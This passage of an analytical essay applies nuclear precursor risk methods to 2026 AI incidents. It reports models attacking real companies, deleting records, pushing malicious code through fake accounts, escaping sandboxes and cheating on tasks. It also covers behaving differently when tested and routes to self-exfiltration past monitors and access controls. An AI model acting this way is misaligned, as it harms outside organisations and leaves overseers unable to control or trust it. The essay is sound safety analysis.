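- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. This happened in four separate runs.
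- An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic found all four by searching transcripts afterwards. The damage was limited partly because the models kept to the exercise. They did not coordinate with other models or try to hide what they had done.

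The research model's decision to stop was less reassuring because the model continued the attack in most of the reruns that Anthropic started from points in the same transcript. An AI developer can repeat a situation like this and count the outcomes, but nuclear analysts had to estimate how often another crew would have recovered at Byron or Rancho Seco.

Anthropic also tested which safeguards would have worked. The filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth, and those in its "auto mode" would have blocked two of them. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. These results could help an analyst estimate the risk in ordinary use, but they would not lower the incidents' scores, because the incidents occurred in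 tests that Anthropic ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), a government research body, found that Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI concluded that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Under the OECD's definitions, the event could be an incident or only a hazard, depending on whether wasting a volunteer's time counts as harm.

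Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

The law probably did not require Anthropic to report any of its four cases. Nobody was injured, and the models did not deceive Anthropic in the way SB 53 describes. The EU's definition might cover the bulk download of user data, since EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. But lawyers could argue over whether a test that was supposed to be simulated took place in "real-world conditions". The public record of these events therefore depends largely on developers' willingness to search for them and publish the results.

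### Independent review

NRC analysts can score an event without the operator's permission, but outside review of AI incidents mostly depends on the developer's consent. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four cases, initially for eight weeks. The agreement included substantial access to transcripts and staff, which Anthropic could have declined to grant.

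Testing before release is also voluntary. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had bypassed the institute for the first time. A month later, the institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

The disclosures have affected at least one official risk estimate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, as "low" rather than "very low", and cites the recent incidents. An NRC analyst would have to estimate the risk from each incident as a number instead of rating the overall risk in words.

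### The missing reactor-year

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It found the first three cases, which involved six runs. The search missed some tests that also had internet access, and the fourth case occurred in one of those. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four cases, in seven runs, and nothing else as serious.

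| Search or test | Runs with harmful actions | Transcripts or runs examined | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search | 6 | 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 7 | 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |

The rates differ by a factor of more than 14 million, mainly because they measure different things. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model had no reason to attack anyone. AISI tested a very capable model in 43 runs, with a hacking task, internet access and no cyber safeguards. That sample is small, and the 95 percent interval for its rate runs from about 11 to 35 percent.

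None of these totals is a good substitute for reactor-years. The wider search included logs from subagents, helper models that work on part of a task, so one task could produce several transcripts. Each of the seven runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, but a transcript of a task that took seconds would count equally. A better unit might be hours of work in which a model had a reason to break a rule and the means to do it. Developers would have to agree on how to recognise those hours.

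The seven runs were also not independent, because the same outside company had built all the tests. A statistical test that treated them as seven separate failures would exaggerate the evidence, as it would for the eight precursors from the 2003 blackout. The seven runs may be closer to one configuration fault that exposed four models.

### Measured failure rates

Laboratory tests avoid the missing denominator because the testers know how many runs they made. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.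 In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

Gray Swan gives every model the same tasks and applies the same definition of cheating, so its ranking is more informative than a count of complaints. But its rates do not measure how often agents cheat in deployment, because its scenarios offer opportunities to cheat that may be rare in real work.

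Suppose users give an agent 10 million tasks a day. If 1 task in 1,000 offers a similar opportunity to cheat, an agent that cheats 0.8 percent of the time will cheat 80 times a day. If only 1 task in 100,000 offers one, an agent that cheats 62.8 percent of the time will cheat about 63 times a day. The agent with the lower rate causes more incidents because it has more opportunities to cheat. In an event tree, Gray Swan's rate would be a branch probability, and the analyst would still need the frequency of the initiating event.

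The wording of a task can also change the rate. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three versions of the instructions. The strictest version listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent overall, but four models cheated more under stricter instructions.

Kouremetis also shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Under the ordinary instructions, models passed in 41.5 percent of runs, but in only 26.1 percent without cheating. Passes that involved cheating therefore made up 15.4 percent of all runs, or 37.1 percent of passes. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs. Those audits used different models and methods, so the gap does not show that cheating had become 10 or 100 times more common.

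Even with a fixed definition, the count depends on the detector. AISI defines cheating as going outside a test's scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit, and uses a language model to find it. Because the detector misses some cases, AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. If detectors miss more cases each year, recorded cheating could fall while actual cheating stays the same, much as precursor counts can fall when operators file fewer reports.

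Using these rates to judge the danger of a catastrophe requires a further assumption, stated in the title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. This is some evidence that frequent cheating is a warning sign, but it does not establish a fixed ratio between minor and severe failures. US reactors did not have a fixed ratio either.

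### Models replaced within months

Many US reactors have run for decades, so analysts can compare a plant with its own past. AI models do not last long enough for this. *Anthropic's too-scary-to-release AI hacking tool is actually coming out* (Schenck, 2026) dates the release of Mythos 5 to 9 June 2026. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.1 12 weeks later, on 1 September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) ten weeks after that, on 9 November.

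A model's failure rate can be measured precisely even if the model is in use only briefly. Three million independent runs without a failure would show, at 95 percent confidence, that the rate is no more than about 1 in a million, and a large developer can collect that many runs quickly. The NRC gets data much more slowly, since the reactors it regulates add fewer than 100 reactor-years a year. But a precise rate for one model may not apply to the next. In Anthropic's simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.

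Developers can also take longer to find a fault than to replace the model. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. By September, Anthropic had studied this case less closely than the others, partly because it involved an early version of an older model with different training.

The tests also change. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and Anthropic has added evaluations for the kind of behaviour seen in its incidents. If AISI records fewer escapes next year, the restricted internet access may explain the drop better than any change in the models.

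A constant rate can also be misleading. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that cheating could become more harmful even if models cheat no more often, because more capable models could do more damage and be harder to catch. The same rule-breaking may therefore be more dangerous in a newer model, whereas a failed diesel generator of a given type is about as dangerous this year as last year.

### When a model recognises a test

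One of the largest recorded improvements is in how Claude models behave in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

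These figures probably do not count every departure from the sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases but then misbehaved far less often than earlier models. If Pogorelec's figures come from this test, most of the improvement is in how models behave once outside. A precursor programme would have to decide whether reaching outside is itself the precursor, and that choice could change the count for the newest models by a factor of six to eleven.

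The improvement may also depend on models recognising the test. Unlike a diesel generator, a model might behave better because it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one pre-release test, a version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a more relevant figure from Anthropic, which examined the models' internal activity during audits. In 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, this linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether this awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

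A rough calculation shows why that estimate matters. Suppose that awareness prevents all misuse in a share *a* of runs and has no effect in the rest. The rate without awareness is then:

observed rate ÷ (1 − *a*)

If *a* were 43 percent, the 3.1 percent rate for Mythos 5.2 would rise to 5.4 percent, still far below the 39 percent for Mythos 5. If *a* were 96 percent, it would rise to 78 percent, twice the older model's rate. To explain the whole improvement, awareness would have to prevent misuse in about 92 percent of runs. The three percentages come from different tests, so this calculation is only illustrative, but it suggests that much of the improvement is real unless awareness affects behaviour far more often than Anthropic's audits indicate.

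Awareness of being tested could also bias the estimate in the other direction. In Anthropic's simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after saying that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better when they believe the victims are real. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A precursor programme could adopt that rule for failures, but its analysts would still need to know how much to trust a model that behaves well in a test it has recognised.

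## Whether an AI incident can be given a probability of catastrophe

If an AI agent breaks out of its test environment, as several did in 2026, a precursor analyst would treat the breakout as certain and calculate the chance that every remaining safeguard fails too. For a reactor, that chance comes from a plant model that engineers have corrected for decades. *The fair reward problem* (2019) points out that most other industries have no models this mature. AI developers don't either, although they have some of the parts of such a model.

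### What the calculation needs

An event tree needs a defined end state. The NRC's trees stop at core damage, which falls well short of a public disaster, but engineers can define it physically and recognise it when it happens. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of 15 July, has a vaguer end point. Its section on misalignment is about models that misuse their access to an organisation's systems in ways that make serious harm more likely later, for example by deliberately doing poor safety research. Two analysts could agree on everything such a model did and still disagree about whether it had reached the end state.

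A narrower end state would be easier to use. One of the eight pathways in Anthropic's report is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make it up) to outside computers and runs there. Anyone who found the copy could confirm that this had happened. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used a similar target, rogue deployment, in a pilot study of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The probability of either outcome would not be a probability of catastrophe, just as a core damage frequency is not an estimate of deaths.

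The analyst also needs a list of the sequences that lead to the end state. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and argues that PRA fits AI poorly because it assumes analysts can specify most failures in advance, while general-purpose models work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that ruling out the eight pathways Anthropic had thought about and prepared for is little evidence about a threat it had not thought of. The Lewis group had the same worry about reactors in 1978, but reactor analysts could work backwards from the physical fact that nearly every route to core damage involves losing the water that cools the fuel. Self-exfiltration has a comparable bottleneck, since a very large file has to leave the developer's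 network, but a category as broad as "catastrophe" has no such bottleneck.

Failure rates for individual barriers are the easiest part to estimate, because a developer can stage thousands of attacks on a safeguard and count how many succeed. But the staged attacks have to resemble real ones for the rate to be accurate. A monitor that catches every openly malicious agent could still miss one like Mythos 5, whose reasoning treated real targets as simulated.

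The hardest part is estimating how the failures depend on each other. Analysts have estimates of how often one cause disables two diesel generators. No comparable record exists for AI safeguards, and there are good reasons to expect their failures to share causes. Anthropic's first claim is that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade oversight unnoticed. According to Mowshowitz, the company concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

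The reviewer can also have the same weakness as the system under review. Anthropic used Claude to search transcripts for more incidents, and a situation that misleads Claude as an agent might also mislead it as a reviewer.

Analysts can represent such links with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Jackson and colleagues recommend these networks for attacks in which each stage depends on the one before, but warn that experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated numbers for them. Most of the probabilities needed to build such a network are missing.

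### An invented example

Suppose an agent has left its test environment, and the end state is a copy of the model running on computers that its developer can't shut down. Three barriers remain. An automatic monitor misses the agent's actions 1 time in 100, and the access controls on the weights fail 1 time in 100. If both fail, the staff are too slow to stop the transfer 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, the score is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000.

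Now suppose the agent can sometimes find an administrator's password, which lets it both switch off the logs that the monitor reads and access the weights. If this causes a tenth of each barrier's failures, the common-cause formula for two diesels gives a probability of about 0.0011 that both barriers fail. If it causes all of them, the probability is 0.01.

Finally, suppose the analyst has overlooked a second copy of the weights, which a contractor keeps on a server that none of the three barriers protects. In one breakout in 100, the agent copies the weights from that server.

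| Assumption | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All three barriers fail independently | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| The password explains a tenth of the failures | 0.0011 × 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| The password explains all of the failures | 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.001 |
| A tenth, plus the contractor's server | 0.0001 + 0.01 | 0.01 |

The score rises by a factor of a thousand, even though each barrier's failure rate stays the same. By the NRC's definitions, the incident would be an ordinary precursor in the first row, while in the last its score would be ten times the threshold for a significant precursor. The priorities change as well. Making the monitor ten times as reliable would cut the first score by a factor of ten but would barely affect the last, because 99 percent of that risk comes from the path through the contractor's server.

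Experience so far is too limited to show which row is closest to the truth. None of the seven runs in which Anthropic's models entered real systems is known to have ended in self-exfiltration. Even if the runs had been independent, seven without self-exfiltration would be compatible with a probability as high as 35 percent per run.

*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) shows a similar gap in a calculation for an industrial process where people and AI share control. Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate protection layers, such as 1 in 100 for the control system, gave an accident probability of 1 × 10⁻⁷. A Bayesian network that included causes of AI failure and human error gave 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ with optimistic inputs and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ with pessimistic ones, about 76 and 1,100 times the first result. The two methods differed in inputs as well as structure, so dependence between failures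 may explain only part of the difference.

### Adapting risk assessment to AI

Some researchers have tried to build the missing models. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) starts with a systematic search for hazards. An assessor works through four groups of system properties: the system's capabilities, its knowledge, the things it has access to, and the parts of society it could affect. For each property, the assessor considers how it could cause harm, alone or combined with others, through the system's incompetence as well as its skill.

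The assessor then traces possible routes forwards, from a property of the system to harm in society, and backwards, from a harm to the properties that would make it possible. The backward search could reveal routes that the forward search misses. In the invented example, an analyst working forwards from the agent's test environment might never think of the contractor, but working backwards from "a copy of the weights is outside" would lead them to ask where all the copies are.

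A workbook guides the assessor through these steps, with standard scales for judging likelihood and severity. The assessor then fills in a report card with a band for each kind of risk and the reasoning for it. An NRC analyst can calculate a diesel generator's failure probability from past failures, but AI has too little history for the framework to derive exact probabilities this way. The framework is therefore more useful for finding sequences than for estimating failure rates, and two assessors could follow it carefully and still choose different bands.

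### Models of AI-assisted cyberattack

Cyberattacks are easier to model because they already happen without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models, each for a different kind of attack. The researchers first estimated the harm from each kind without AI, then how much AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Expected harm is roughly the product of these four factors, so if AI raised each by 20 percent, expected harm would about double.

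The models link these changes to scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, says the relationship between a model's capabilities and real-world risk is too complex to calculate directly. Experts therefore estimate each factor at several levels of capability, discuss their answers and revise them. For some estimates, language models simulated the experts. A computer then draws values from the estimated ranges many times and runs each set through a Bayesian network.

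The results showed that AI increased the expected harm compared with a world without AI, though for different reasons in different kinds of attack. This comparison can be useful even if the absolute figures are poor, because an error in the baseline affects both sides. The uncertainty ranges need more caution because they do not include the chance that the model left out an important kind of attack. According to the companion paper, they express how unsure the experts were within the model.

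Engineers burst steel discs to check part of the Davis-Besse estimate. Researchers could similarly test parts of a cyberattack model by measuring how often people with and without AI complete one stage of an attack. Testing the whole model would require reliable counts of real attacks and of how many used AI. Jackson and colleagues list validation among the field's open problems.

### From a small test to millions of requests

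*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) addresses the narrower problem that a model may behave well in a few thousand test requests and still do something dangerous once it has handled a billion. The researchers estimate each test request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones found in a sample grow in a regular way as the sample gets bigger, so the researchers extend that trend to the number of requests expected in deployment.

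Suppose, in an invented example, that the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. In the researchers' model, it shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in requests, so it falls to 4.5, then 3.4, then 2.5 at a million requests. The worst of those million requests would produce the behaviour about 1 time in 340. A tester who ran each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

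The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as the researchers had used to make them. The behaviours forecast included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power. The method relies on extreme value theory, like one of Modarres's models for precursors, but it is easier to test. A developer can check a forecast by running more requests, without having to wait for a rare event as hydrologists do with floods.

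The forecast still depends on the test requests resembling those in deployment, and a new kind of user could break the trend. It also covers only one part of an event tree. It can estimate how often an agent will try to leave its test environment, or how often a monitor will approve something it should have blocked, but it can't estimate what happens once both have occurred.

No developer or regulator appears to have published a precursor programme for AI agents. The closest proposal, *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026), looks for warning signs in humanoid robots, such as a tilting torso. It reports that about 73 percent of accidents involved at least two overlapping signs within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Its model estimated the probability of an accident at about 0.8 when three signs occurred together. Researchers can estimate such a figure because robots fall over often enough to count, but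 they have no sample of AI catastrophes.

### Anthropic's risk estimate and METR's review

Anthropic's August report comes closest to an event tree for misalignment at a real company. It divides the risk by whether the misalignment is already known and how widely it affects a model's behaviour. It then breaks each part into three factors:

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm not prevented

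Anthropic rates most of these factors in words, such as "unlikely" or "low", rather than numbers. Mowshowitz objects that the formula is an accounting identity, true by definition but of little use unless somebody can measure the factors. The same is true of the formula for a reactor's CCDP, which became useful because operators had records of how often pumps and diesels failed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there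 were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it did not independently measure the barriers. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions.

If METR is right about the reason, the most important barrier to catastrophe after a breakout is the model's limited capability. Developers are working to remove that barrier. Suppose that, in the invented example, a copy of the current model could keep itself running for long only 1 time in 100, while a copy of its successor could do so 1 time in 2. With this step included, the same breakout would score 50 times as high for the successor.

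The successor would probably also be better at getting past the three other barriers. If each failed three times as often, the score would rise by another factor of 27, for a total factor of 1,350. Greater capability is therefore a shared cause of failure. Reactors have no close equivalent, since installing a new pump does not make the diesel generators less reliable.

Better alignment could have the opposite effect. In Anthropic's simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took severely harmful actions less often. That should make breakouts rarer, and it would also lower the score of a breakout if the newer models were more likely to stop once they were outside. Analysts would therefore need to state which model a score applies to and recalculate the scores of old incidents for each new model.

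They would have little time to do so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research. Models that a company keeps for its own use would need scores too. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos.

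### Whether a rough score is better than none

A numerical score is useful mainly because it lets critics see which assumption they disagree with. The published calculations for the Browns Ferry fire, for instance, show that most of the dispute between Oak Ridge and the nuclear industry was over a single number. Nobody could have located the disagreement so precisely if one side had called the risk "high" and the other "low".

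METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report shows the same advantage on a small scale. The February report argued, partly based on a staff survey, that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that the summary counted a missing answer as a negative one, and that the sample was too small to show much about the overall risk. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests. METR could check the survey because Anthropic had supplied specific results.

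Critics of scoring can reply that people remember the number and forget the assumptions. WASH-1400 had this problem, even though it used real failure data for most of the equipment. An AI score of 1 in 100,000 would look just as precise as a reactor score, but it might depend on the assumption that three untested barriers fail independently.

A more fundamental objection is that an AI agent may try to get past the barriers. Analysts can estimate a diesel generator's failure rate from past tests because the generator does not choose when to fail. An agent, however, can look for the weakest barrier and try again after a failed attempt. If a barrier stops 99 percent of attempts, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once.

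Repeated attempts also give the developer more chances to notice. Anthropic argues in its report that a model would probably have to try many times to cause serious harm, and that monitoring would probably catch at least one attempt. If a monitor catches only 5 percent of attempts, the chance that it misses 100 in a row is about 0.6 percent. But this calculation also assumes that the misses are independent. If the agent has found something the monitor never checks, the monitor will miss all 100 attempts. Mowshowitz doubts Anthropic's argument partly because the company did not notice its models' real intrusions until it searched old transcripts.

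The objections rule out publishing a single probability of catastrophe for an AI incident today, but they are weaker against doing the calculation and publishing the whole range. In the invented example, a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 would be useless for deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but the developer would still learn from it that looking for stray copies of the weights matters more than improving the monitor.

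### Ranking incidents without probabilities

A developer or regulator could instead rank incidents by how much protection remained. Ayoub and colleagues describe the conditional probability of core damage as a measure of the remaining defence that analysts can use to compare events. As with reactor events, errors that affect every score alike would have little effect on the ranking.

An analyst can sometimes tell which of two incidents is more serious without using probabilities. This is possible whenever one incident defeated every barrier that the other did and at least one more. For example, if two agents escape from identical environments and the monitor catches only one of them, the escape it missed is more serious, whatever the failure rates of the other barriers.

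Most pairs of incidents are harder to compare, because shared causes can change their order as well as their scores. Suppose that in a second invented incident, an agent already has legitimate access to the weights and tries to copy them. Two barriers remain, with failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 50, so the score is 1 in 5,000. If the breakout's three barriers are independent, this is 20 times the breakout's score. But if the stolen password causes every failure of the monitor and access controls, the breakout scores 1 in 1,000 and is the more serious incident.

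Analysts could rank AI incidents several times under different assumptions, as Cottrell and colleagues did for reactor events in 1984. An incident that stays near the top of every ranking deserves attention first. If an incident moves from tenth place to first when analysts assume a shared cause, the developer has a reason to test for that cause.

AI developers can run such tests more easily than reactor operators can. Anthropic has restarted its models from points in the transcript of a real incident. A developer could repeat the run in a sealed copy of the environment with the monitor switched off, with the access controls weakened, and with both changes, and count how often the agent got further. If the two barriers failed together much more often than their separate failure rates implied, the developer would have measured part of the dependence that the invented example had to assume.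 The developer would still have to use judgement to estimate the probabilities of the later steps, in which a copy survives outside and does serious harm.
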